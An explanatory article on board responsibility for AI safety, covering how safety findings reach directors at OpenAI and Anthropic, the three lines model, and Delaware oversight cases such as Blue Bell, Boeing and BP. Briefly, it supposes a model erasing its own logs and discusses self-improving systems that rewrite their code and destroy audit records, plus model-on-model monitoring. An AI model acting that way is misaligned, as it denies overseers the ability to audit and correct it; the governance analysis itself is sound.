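# Board responsibility for AI safety

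## What boards do and where AI safety work sits in a company

Board responsibility for AI safety is the part of corporate governance that covers what an AI company's directors should know, decide and answer for when its models could cause serious harm. It arises mainly at frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies employ researchers who test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and who build safeguards against misuse. The companies also have chief executives, investors and revenue targets, and a researcher's results must pass through that structure before the company acts on them.

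### What a board decides and what it leaves to others

A board of directors is legally in charge of a company. It appoints and supervises the chief executive, and can dismiss them. The board leaves daily management to the chief executive and other senior executives, and keeps a short list of matters for itself. *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog article by Robert Maciejko and three co-authors, draws up that list from British, American and international governance rules: the company's purpose, ethics and legal compliance; its strategy; where its money and talent go; how much risk it runs; and who leads it. The article argues that AI calls for no new duty. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) gives examples of how a board could use its existing powers at an AI company: it could replace a chief executive who repeatedly puts profit before safety, block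 a partnership with the military, or set up an ethics board.

Boards do much of their work in committees, small groups of directors who oversee a defined area such as audit, pay or safety. A committee can spend hours on papers that the full board would skim, then report back. Ammanath, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, cites a survey by her firm, Deloitte, in which 72% of boards had at least one committee responsible for overseeing risk. Advisers disagree about how boards should assign AI oversight. Ammanath suggests forming a dedicated group of directors or widening an existing committee's remit, while Maciejko and his co-authors would divide the work among existing committees rather than create a new one.

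Most members of an audit committee are usually independent directors, who have no job in the company and no tie to it that would compromise their judgement. They also work part-time. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes the result as a principal-agent problem, in which the board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives do the work that creates and controls it and know far more about it. Executives may tell directors what they think directors want to hear. Maciejko and his co-authors, who advise boards, describe a type of board they often meet, which delegates AI to the chief technology officer and receives "a sanitized two-page update once a quarter".

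Even a specialist board committee may get its information from the people whose decisions it oversees. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, and under OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* of September 2024, company leadership briefs that committee on the safety evaluations for major releases.

### The route of a safety finding

Suppose a researcher at OpenAI tests an unreleased model and finds that it can give a novice working instructions for part of the process of making a biological weapon. The route such a finding would take is set out in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. This is the company's safety framework, its published rules on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or pauses. The text dates from April 2025, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that a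 new version was on the way.

Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers and compares the scores with levels it fixed in advance. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. A worrying ability may never reach the panel because nobody ran the test that would have shown it, or because nobody tried hard enough to draw it out. OpenAI treats any one measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do. Schuett adds that the people who evaluate a model during training are often the people building it, and that because they want to release it, they may play down a worrying result without noticing.

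OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can conclude that the model has crossed a danger threshold, conclude that it has not and recommend no further action, or ask for deeper study. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report on how the harm could come about, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group then makes a recommendation but has no further power. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and chair to one-year terms and can renew those terms. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that leadership may decide without it.

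The finding reaches the chief executive, who decides whether to release the model and accept the remaining risk. If the chief executive reads the report, judges the risk acceptable and releases the model, the finding may go no further, without anyone having broken a rule.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse decisions. These powers are strong, but directors can use them only if they know there is something to review. The appendix that sets out these roles does not require anyone to tell the committee when the chief executive has overruled the advisory group, or require the board to approve a release beforehand.

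Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, staff experts draft a risk report every three to six months and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Directors therefore see the criticism only after the decision has been made. Approval by the board and the trust is required only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers that rival models already pose.

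Management can also change how safety findings reach the board. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Whichever account is right, the hypothetical finding would start with a team of this kind, and OpenAI's framework lets the chief executive decide the resources for such work.

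Both companies have separate channels for escalating problems to someone with authority to act on them. Any OpenAI employee may raise concerns about violations of the framework or how the company applies it, and may ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches anonymously to more than one recipient. The board gets a quarterly update on these reports, and prompt notice of any that the company has substantiated and that involve a material safety risk. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, the possible recipients must include at least one director.

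These routes can get a concern past someone who blocks it, but at Anthropic the channel is for breaches of the policy. A researcher who thinks the chief executive followed every step and still accepted too much risk has no breach to report. That opinion is more likely to reach a director through the criticism attached to the risk report.

### The three lines model

Banks and other large companies have also long struggled to get bad news to directors, and they usually respond with the three lines model. It divides risk work among those who take the risks, those who set and monitor controls, and internal auditors who check both. The model spread quickly after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% said their organisation followed it.

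In the biological-weapon case, the first line is the research team that trains the model, and this team owns the risk. It trains the model to refuse questions about weapons, tests whether the refusals hold, and restricts access where they fail.

The second line is a risk team elsewhere in management. It turns the company's risk tolerance, the level of a given risk the company has decided to accept, into a pass mark for the safeguard. It also challenges the researchers, for instance by asking why they tried to break the refusals only in English. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group resembles this line more than any other because it has expertise and can object, but belongs to management.

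Internal audit, the third line, consists of staff who are independent of management, test whether controls work and report to the board. An auditor might check whether the risk team set the pass mark before or after it saw the results, sit in on the meeting where staff interpreted them, or hire outsiders to attack the safeguard. According to Schuett, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. He found no sign in the public record as of 2024 that frontier developers had either post.

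External evaluators, which test a developer's models or controls, are outside all three lines. They are more independent than any employee, but they may lack context, companies may keep sensitive work from them, and an audit usually captures a single moment. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess the company's models and safeguards from inside, which may ease some of these problems.

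Nobody really knows how well the model works. Schuett looked for good studies of whether it reduces risk and found none. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units. The sample is small, however, and a perceived fall is weaker evidence than a measured one. Critics say that first-line staff are rewarded for growth, and that the risk team may lack the skill to challenge them and may not realise that it sees only what they choose to show it. They add that auditors can arrive too late or side with management, and that with three layers of checking, everyone may assume somebody else has checked.

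### What research can settle and what it cannot

Even perfect reporting would give a board only information. Researchers can answer some questions about a model by experiment, such as how often a safeguard fails or whether the model has a dangerous ability. For example, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, that its model Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This made Astra the first of its models to reach the level the company calls Critical.

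Suppose a filter lets through one dangerous request in 10,000, and attackers make a million attempts in a year. The expected number of successes is 100. A stricter filter that fails once in 100,000 attempts cuts this to 10, but it needs more computing power and turns away more legitimate biologists. Researchers can estimate all of these numbers, but they cannot derive from them whether 10 successes are tolerable, or whether cutting successes from 100 to 10 is worth the money and the lost customers.

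OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has the same division. OpenAI measures a model's abilities and sorts them into tiers, then separately determines whether the risk left after safeguards falls within "acceptable levels". The harms the framework covers include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, figures that people chose rather than derived from experiments.

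Spending is also a decision of this kind. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. An engineer can measure that overhead and estimate how much misbehaviour the monitoring catches, but whoever controls the budget decides whether to pay for it. They also decide whether to forgo revenue. Several developers have promised to pause if their safeguards fall short of a model's abilities, and Schuett observes that a pause would cost so much that the people involved have strong incentives to find the safeguards adequate. Responsibility for harm depends on the law and on how the company allocates duties, not on the results of model tests.

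Measuring a model's capabilities and deciding how to respond are harder to separate than this suggests. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that confidently ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not show that the model was under it. This is a decision about who should bear the consequences of uncertainty, though it is easy to mistake for a test result. As the tests get less conclusive, the decision depends more on the judgment of whoever interprets them.

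### Three views of who should decide

One view is that the board must be responsible for AI safety, including the decisions that research leaves open, because no one else inside the company can overrule the chief executive. A safety lead who loses an argument with the chief executive has no recourse unless the board is willing to listen. Risk tolerance is also tied to revenue, spending and strategy, which boards already oversee, so handing safety to a specialist would separate it from the budget that pays for it. Directors also have a legal duty of oversight, which requires them to try in good faith to set up a system that reports serious risks to them and to respond to what it reports, and courts can hold them to account for this.

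Defenders of this view do not think directors need to run the tests. Maciejko and his co-authors want directors to ask the right questions and insist on evidence. A board that lacks knowledge can recruit members who have it. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has added Paul Christiano to its board. He led the company's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021.

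A rival view would give the decision to technical staff, partly because many directors know too little about AI. In surveys that Maciejko et al. collected for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, two-thirds of directors said that their boards did not know enough about AI, 23% called themselves fluent in it, and 26% said that their boards discussed it at every meeting. Those surveys cover companies in general, and directors of frontier developers may well know more. Another argument for this view is that developers make choices about data, training and testing every day, and those choices have already shaped the model by the time a board holds its quarterly meeting. If the test results need interpretation, the people who ran the tests also know best how far to trust them.

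Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, calls AI workers the real experts and argues that regulators, too, will always know less than these workers and learn it later. She would give staff part of the decision through a second chamber, which they would elect. It would sit beside the board, choose top management jointly with it and hold a veto over the main strategic decisions. A full version of the view would go further and let the people who understand a model stop its release on their own authority.

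The third view is that companies cannot police themselves, and that authority must lie with regulators or the public. A catastrophe would mostly hurt outsiders, who cannot elect directors or dismiss executives. Directors and staff work for an organisation that loses money when it waits. Ferreras quotes an open letter in which AI workers said that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. The signatories did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would change this.

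Even a company with a conscientious board and staff who speak freely has no control over its competitors' models. Anthropic gives this as its reason for no longer promising to keep its own risks at an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals do. It reasons that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It would prefer that third parties govern all relevant frontier developers and decide whether each one's case for safety is good enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise asks governments to enact safety and security requirements, and to strengthen public institutions so that they can test models before release.

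## Blue Bell: when courts hold directors responsible for oversight

The argument that boards are responsible for AI safety rests partly on directors' duty of oversight, which courts developed in cases about other industries. The case that most strengthened this duty involved Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker. In early 2015, listeria bacteria from its factories contaminated its products. Eight people fell ill, and three of them died.

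In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, then Chief Justice Strine (2019) gave the Delaware Supreme Court's account of what led up to the outbreak. He took the facts from a shareholder's complaint and the board's own minutes. The case had not yet gone to trial, so the facts were untested, and at that stage a court must draw every fair inference in the plaintiff's favour.

### What management knew and what the board heard

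From 2009, inspectors kept finding problems at Blue Bell's three plants. In Texas, condensation dripped into empty ice cream cartons, and it was still dripping when federal inspectors came back ten months later. They reported the problem directly to the chief executive, Paul Kruse. Tests then found listeria five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014.

According to the complaint, none of this reached the directors. The board met regularly, but its minutes do not match the information management had at the time.

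| Date | What management had | What the board minutes record |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Two lab reports of listeria at the Oklahoma plant within five days | No mention |
| April 2014 | More listeria, and three bacterial counts far above legal limits | A brief discussion of plant operations, and a good report from the state environmental regulator |
| September 2014 | Repeated positive tests over the year | An outside sanitation audit "went well" |
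| 19 February 2015 | Notice from Texas health officials of listeria in Blue Bell samples | No mention |
| 25 February 2015 | A limited recall, two days old | The first recorded discussion of the problem |
| 25 March 2015 | A second recall, and a suspected link to infections in Kansas | A resolution supporting the chief executive and staff |

The directors did hear about food safety when the news was good, much as Schuett's warning about executives would predict.

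On 20 April 2015 Blue Bell recalled all its products. It shut all its plants, laid off more than a third of its workforce and ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment that diluted existing shareholders. In February 2016 the board voted to remove Kruse, the chief executive, as chairman. Kruse threatened to resign, and the board voted to reinstate him.

### The duty before Blue Bell

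Directors of an American company owe duties under the law of the state where it is incorporated. Blue Bell is incorporated in Delaware. So are almost all the leading AI developers, according to *The Ungovernable Machine*, a Stanford Law School essay on AI systems that improve themselves.

Delaware's oversight duty dates from a case about kickbacks. Caremark, a health care company, had paid doctors for consulting and research, and some of those doctors referred patients to it whose bills the government paid. Federal law forbids payment for such referrals. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all, and shareholders sued to make the directors repay the company.

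Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, only had to decide whether a proposed settlement was fair. He thought a court was very unlikely to have found that the directors breached their duties. They had a written policy against paying for referrals, an internal audit plan and a committee that had reviewed a clean report from the outside auditor. The shareholders dropped a demand that some directors give up stock options, and the settlement gave Caremark a new compliance committee.

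Allen wrote that directors have a duty to satisfy themselves, in good faith, that the company's reporting system will bring them the right information in time. Directors who did not know about wrongdoing are liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as never trying to set up a reporting system. Allen called this possibly the hardest claim in corporate law for a plaintiff to win.

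The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after employees failed to comply with a federal law on suspicious transactions. The court said directors can be liable if they put no reporting system or controls in place, or if they put a system in place and then consciously fail to monitor it, so that they never learn of problems that need their attention. In either case, according to the ruling as quoted in Compliance Week, a plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. AmSouth's shareholders lost because the board had devoted considerable resources to complying with the law that employees broke.

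*Stone* also made oversight part of the duty of loyalty, which concerns bad faith, rather than the duty of care, which concerns carelessness. A Delaware company's charter can exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty. Directors who knowingly failed to supervise may therefore have to pay damages even if the charter protects those who supervised badly.

### What the court decided in 2019

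Jack Marchand, a Blue Bell shareholder, brought a derivative suit, a suit on the company's behalf. Such a claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder must normally either ask the board to bring it or show that the board could not consider the request impartially.

The claims against Kruse and another executive depended on whether one director, W.J. Rankin, could decide impartially about suing Kruse. Blue Bell's directors held 15 votes between them, and the lower court had found seven compromised, one short of a majority. The Supreme Court found that Rankin's vote was compromised too. Kruse's father had given Rankin, a retired finance chief, his first job at the company, and the Kruse family had led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after Rankin. Rankin had opposed Kruse over the chairmanship, but Strine thought that voting against someone was a much smaller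 matter than suing him.

Marchand claimed that the board had breached its duty of oversight. The lower court dismissed the claim because Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside audits, government inspections and regular reports from management on operations. In its view, Marchand's real complaint was that the system worked badly. The Supreme Court responded that nearly all of these measures existed for management's use. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside for the subject and no rule about what management had to report. The court called food safety "essential and mission critical" at a company that made only ice cream, and said a board that made no effort to hear about it had not made the good-faith effort the law requires.

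The directors pointed out that executives regularly briefed them on operations. Strine answered that executives mention operations at every board meeting of every company, so the duty would require nothing if such briefings were enough.

The decision allowed Marchand to gather evidence for a trial, but it did not hold any director liable, and it left boards wide discretion over the kind of oversight system they build. His case got that far because shareholders can demand some internal records, and the minutes barely mentioned food safety. Delaware has since passed a law restricting this access, partly in response to a growing number of oversight suits. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) reported in February that the state's Supreme Court was considering whether the law was constitutional.

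The trial opened that month. Kruse testified that Blue Bell's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports and that the board met monthly and kept detailed minutes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026). The judge pressed executives about sanitation complaints from the US Army. After the trial ended in late March, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable, even though their testimony about the reporting system had drawn some skepticism from the judge. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Until it does, *Marchand* is good evidence of what gets a suit past dismissal, but weak evidence of when courts will hold directors liable.

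### Executives who keep bad news to themselves

If the complaint is right, Blue Bell's managers had the warnings and kept them from the board. In 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears these cases first, held in a suit over McDonald's that senior executives also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility. They must try in good faith to set up ways of learning about problems, and must report serious warnings to those above them. The executive in that case had run human resources and faced allegations of sexual misconduct. The court later dismissed the case against the McDonald's directors, who had tried to repair the company's culture.

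At an AI company, this duty could apply to a chief technology officer or a head of safety. For instance, if a monitoring team reported that a model had begun erasing its own logs, the executive in charge could not ignore the report. As with directors, a plaintiff would have to prove bad faith.

### From ice cream to AI models

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Stanford Law School's essay found that nobody had yet brought a case over self-improving systems. The Court of Chancery has ruled in a fraud case that a company may be liable if it lures investors by presenting AI as a working product when it is not, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026). That ruling does not settle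 how a board should supervise safety.

Any plaintiff bringing an oversight claim about AI would therefore have to argue from cases like Blue Bell's. Like Blue Bell, OpenAI and Anthropic each depend on essentially one kind of product, and their management holds test results that directors cannot produce themselves. A developer whose board had no safety committee, no scheduled discussion of safety and no rule on what management must report would be in much the same position as Blue Bell.

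However, both boards have such arrangements. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic has regular risk reports. Strine observed that plaintiffs usually lose when a board can point to a relevant committee, a protocol for regular reports or outside monitors. Boeing's directors created a safety committee after two fatal crashes, and in August 2026 they won dismissal of a suit over a later accident (Wachtell Lipton, 2026). But a committee does not fully protect directors. Stanford Law School cites *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), in which an audit committee failed to act on years of warnings about irregular transactions, and the court refused to accept the outward signs of oversight as a defence.

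Strine's reasoning also applies less well to AI. He treated food safety as critical to Blue Bell because the company could thrive only if customers trusted its ice cream. If an AI model helped someone engineer a pathogen, most of the people killed would not be the developer's customers. A developer could therefore prosper for years while running a risk that falls mainly on others.

It is also harder to decide whether AI safety is mission critical at Alphabet and Meta, because they sell many things besides AI models. A Stanford Law School essay argues that what matters is whether a risk is central to the company's operations, and that a failure in technology underlying ten products could do more damage than a failure in one. That seems right, but the essay concedes that no court has yet treated the safety of self-improving AI as mission critical, and that Delaware judges have not automatically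 extended the label to software.

Suppose again that a developer finds its new model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer has a working safety committee, but the chief executive reads the report, releases the model and never tells the board about the finding. The directors are probably not liable, because they set up a system and cannot have knowingly ignored a warning that never reached them. The chief executive is more likely to be liable because of the McDonald's ruling.

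If the chief executive does tell the board, and the directors spend a day on the evidence before approving the release, they may be even safer from liability, provided no law forbids the release. They informed themselves and made the kind of decision courts leave to directors. The oversight duty can help get information to the board, but it doesn't limit the risk an informed board may accept.

### Catastrophic risks that break no law

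In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit accusing Citigroup's directors of failing to oversee its exposure to subprime mortgages, which had lost the company billions of dollars. The shareholders did not dispute that Citigroup had procedures for monitoring risk. The court held that the oversight duty does not override the business judgment rule, under which judges do not second-guess honest and informed business decisions. Companies exist to take commercial risks, and after a large loss almost any risk looks reckless. But directors may not break the law, even when the profit would exceed the fine.

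The same distinction was at issue in a 2022 case against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company. Attackers had used its updates to get into the networks of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. The Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' suit because they had not shown bad faith, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed. Stanford Law School concludes that Delaware courts have not held directors liable for failing to monitor a pure business risk unless the directors ignored red flags in bad faith or the company violated the law.

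If no statute forbids releasing a model that might help cause mass deaths, a court could well treat that danger as an ordinary business risk, even though it hardly seems like one. The oversight suits that have survived since *Marchand* mostly allege some legal wrong, such as suspicious opioid shipments at the drug distributor Cencora, the misuse of personal data at Meta, or the concealment of sexual assaults at the property company eXp.

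A shareholder suing over AI could cite Strine's description of the duty, which covers a company's operational viability and financial performance as well as its legal compliance. An AI catastrophe could destroy all three. But Strine also wrote of a company's "central compliance risks", and because unsafe food was both deadly and illegal, the court never had to decide whether the danger or the illegality mattered. Under the existing cases, a claim about a catastrophic but legal risk would probably fail unless the directors had received a specific warning and deliberately ignored it.

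New AI statutes narrow this gap. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report to the state, so directors who knowingly ignore these duties are ignoring the law. Stanford Law School cautions that a missed report would not prove bad faith by itself and would be only one fact among several. The duties also leave open the largest decision, whether to release a model, because a developer could meet them all and still lawfully release a dangerous one.

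Liability would depend largely on what the directors knew. In the Stanford essay's example, a board whose lawyers never mentioned SB 53 has a governance problem, whereas a board that heard the advice and ignored it has a bad-faith problem. This follows from *Stone*, but it is uncomfortable because the worse-informed board is less exposed to liability. *Marchand* is the main limit on this advantage, since under it a board can be held liable for never having arranged to hear about its central risks.

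### When AI weakens the reporting system

AI can also interfere with the reporting that the oversight duty depends on. Bongiorno and colleagues note that it is often hard to tell why a model behaves as it does, which complicates monitoring. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor Pierluigi Matera considers companies that use AI to detect misconduct or filter internal complaints. Such a system partly determines which warnings directors see. If it misses a danger, the board may not receive a red flag that it could be held responsible for ignoring.

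Matera argues that this leaves the legal standard unchanged but changes how directors prove good faith. Directors do not need to understand the mathematics, but they should know what the system does, have someone validate it and reconsider their reliance on it when there are signs that it is failing. One such sign is that alerts fall while complaints from whistleblowers or regulators rise. This is quite relevant to frontier developers, which use models to monitor other models. Their boards might need reports on how often the monitor fails, as well as on what it catches.

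A Stanford Law School essay makes a more aggressive argument about recursive self-improvement. It uses the term for systems that make lasting changes to the mechanisms that improve them, get better at doing so with each round, and work with limited human approval. When these systems rewrite their own code or training procedures, they can destroy the record linking a result to a decision and to a responsible person, which leaves management with nothing to audit or report to the board.

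The essay treats this loss of control as a design choice. Someone turned off permanent logs to gain speed, or let the system deploy its own code without a person's approval. Monitoring is expensive, so leaving it out is a rational way to save money. The essay reasons that this makes the failure deliberate and bad faith easier to argue.

The last step is the weakest, because saving money on monitoring can also look like an ordinary business decision, and the person who switched off the logs was probably an engineer, not a director. The essay largely accepts this later, when it says that poor governance alone would not be enough. The strongest case would be against directors who heard that particular design choices would make the system impossible to monitor and went ahead without requiring adequate controls. The essay advises company lawyers to present the matter to the board as one of safety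 and legal compliance, since a board that treats it as a question of efficiency moves closer to the SolarWinds case. It also recommends that management regularly give directors a file on logs, human approvals and incident plans, which would help a conscientious board and make it harder for a careless one to excuse itself.

### Who can sue and who gets the money

The families of the dead would receive nothing from this suit even if Marchand's side won completely. Damages in a derivative suit go to the company, because the suit is over the company's losses. Blue Bell switched to Marchand's side for a time, after a committee of its board investigated the claims and decided to pursue them itself. In 2024 the committee handed them back to the estate of Marchand, who had died two years earlier.

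After an AI catastrophe, a derivative suit would likewise seek to recover the developer's fines, legal costs and lost business. The damages would not cover harm to the public, even if it far exceeded the developer's own losses, so injured outsiders would need some other legal claim. Shareholders would decide whether to bring the derivative suit, and they may have profited from the company's speed.

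The sums can still be large. Yehonatan Shiman, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers that went to trial in July 2025. It settled for $190 million, and the Cencora case settled for $111 million. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) reports that insurers have often funded such settlements, and gives Blue Bell's limited insurance as a likely reason that its directors ended up in court. Insurance reduces the risk to directors' own savings but does not spare them years of litigation. Companies can also incorporate elsewhere, such as in Texas, where the law presumes that directors act in good faith and plaintiffs must show fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law.

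OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company. Delaware law requires directors of such companies to balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, who would include a model's potential victims. This gives a board a stronger legal basis for delaying a release at shareholders' expense. However, only shareholders, not potential victims, can sue over how directors balance these interests, and in a private company those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. A court will accept any decision by informed and disinterested directors that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could have approved.

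The ordinary oversight duty also applies to these boards. A shareholder might argue that a company founded to develop AI for humanity's benefit has made catastrophic risk central to its business, even if no statute forbids the release. That argument would make the developer's position more like Blue Bell's, but a judge would still have to accept that a stated purpose can make a risk central to a company's business, as food safety law did for Blue Bell.

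## Boeing and BP: what board safety committees changed

Directors who set up a safety committee and regular safety reports have better legal protection in Delaware. The histories of Boeing and BP offer some evidence on whether these arrangements also prevent accidents. Boeing's board had no committee for airplane safety when two of the company's airliners crashed, and it created one in 2019. BP's board already had a safety committee when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010.

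### What Boeing's directors heard about the 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. Shareholders sued the directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery, and *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) allowed the main claim to proceed. The ruling took its facts from the complaint and from internal documents that Boeing had handed over. The parties settled before trial, so no court tested those facts.

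The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to tilt its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The software relied on a single sensor, although sensors of this type had a long record of failure. Boeing's analysts found that a malfunction could be catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, then assumed that pilots would respond within four. In both crashes, the software repeatedly forced the nose down.

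According to the complaint, the directors knew none of this before the first crash. The board had five committees, and none of their charters mentioned airplane safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but mainly financial risk. Engineers could take concerns to an internal Safety Review Board, but middle managers ran the Review Board and it did not report to the directors. When the board approved the MAX in 2011, directors asked about engine options, the schedule and contract penalties. Three people present said that nobody asked how the larger engines would affect safety. In the summer of 2018 a senior manager at the MAX factory wrote to the head of the 737 programme that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing plane, but his warning did not reach the board.

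After the first crash, directors could read about the MCAS software in the newspapers. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to them about the crash a week later and told them the fleet was safe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, soon estimated that without a fix the software would cause a fatal crash every two to three years. Boeing agreed in its own assessment, but management did not brief the board on the danger. Muilenburg instead told directors that a *Wall Street Journal* report about withheld information was false, and he blamed the flight crew.

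At its December meeting, the board set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February 2019, two weeks before the second crash, the directors decided to put off any investigation of their own until regulators had finished theirs.

Boeing's lawyers argued that the directors had overseen safety by monitoring the FAA's certification of the MAX. Zurn answered that the directors had monitored it to judge production schedules and revenue. The FAA's approval also gave them little independent assurance, because it rested on what Boeing had chosen to disclose. Boeing's technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, and the agency removed the software from its report on pilot training.

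The directors had strong financial reasons to ask harder questions. By 2020 Boeing estimated that the crashes and the grounding had cost it more than $22 billion.

### What changed at Boeing after the crashes

On 13 March 2019, the day the FAA grounded the MAX, Muilenburg added safety figures to his monthly report to the board for the first time. They included lost workday cases, recordable injuries and near misses. Figures like these mostly measure workplace safety, and a Boeing factory could have had no injuries while building planes with dangerously flawed software.

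Two days later a director, Arthur Collins, proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He recalled that board meetings at Medtronic, a medical device company where he had also been a director, opened with product safety before anyone discussed money. Collins had been on Boeing's board at the time of the first crash, so the board already had a member who knew how to oversee safety, but the directors did not act on that knowledge until after the second crash.

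In April 2019 the board spent more than two hours on the MAX and set up a committee to examine how Boeing designed and built airplanes. At more than half of the committee's 18 fact-finding sessions, only one director was present. On the committee's advice, the board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee in August. In September Boeing set up an internal safety organisation, which gave employees' complaints their first route to the board.

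These changes did affect what people at the top knew. By late 2019 Muilenburg was getting detailed weekly reports of problems that rank-and-file engineers had raised. He eventually acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the fleet soon after the first crash. If he was right, that information might have saved the 157 people on the second plane. His account is probably the best evidence in Boeing's history that safety reporting matters, though he had an obvious reason to blame missing information for his own decisions.

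Boeing said it was disappointed with Zurn's ruling, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Rules Boeing Directors Must Face Shareholder Claims Over 737 MAX* (2021). Two months later the parties agreed to settle. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aerospace, engineering or product safety, and to appoint an ombudsperson for employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf.

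Minutes after an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 took off on 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that others could repair rivets, and nobody had recorded that it was opened.

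The board's safety committee was then more than four years old. It could hardly have caught this mistake, since even the factory's records did not show that anyone had opened the panel. But directors can ask how often workers remove parts without recording it, and who checks for such cases.

A month later an expert panel published a review of Boeing's safety culture. Congress had told the FAA to convene the panel after the MAX crashes, and it began work well before the door plug failed. The panel found a disconnect between senior management and other employees over safety culture. People at all levels of the company were unaware of its safety metrics. Boeing had reorganised the unit that does certification work for the FAA. This made it harder for managers to retaliate against people who raised problems, but the panel thought they could still do so through pay and furlough rankings.

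These findings suggest that Boeing's board had set up a reporting channel that some employees did not trust. If an engineer decides it is too risky to report a problem, that problem never appears in the directors' papers.

### Texas City and the Baker Panel

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP's chief executive had praised the refinery for its "best year ever" in safety in 2004, based on its low injury rate. Audits and inspections that year had documented serious faults that nobody corrected, according to *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report on the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The Chemical Safety Board is a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents.

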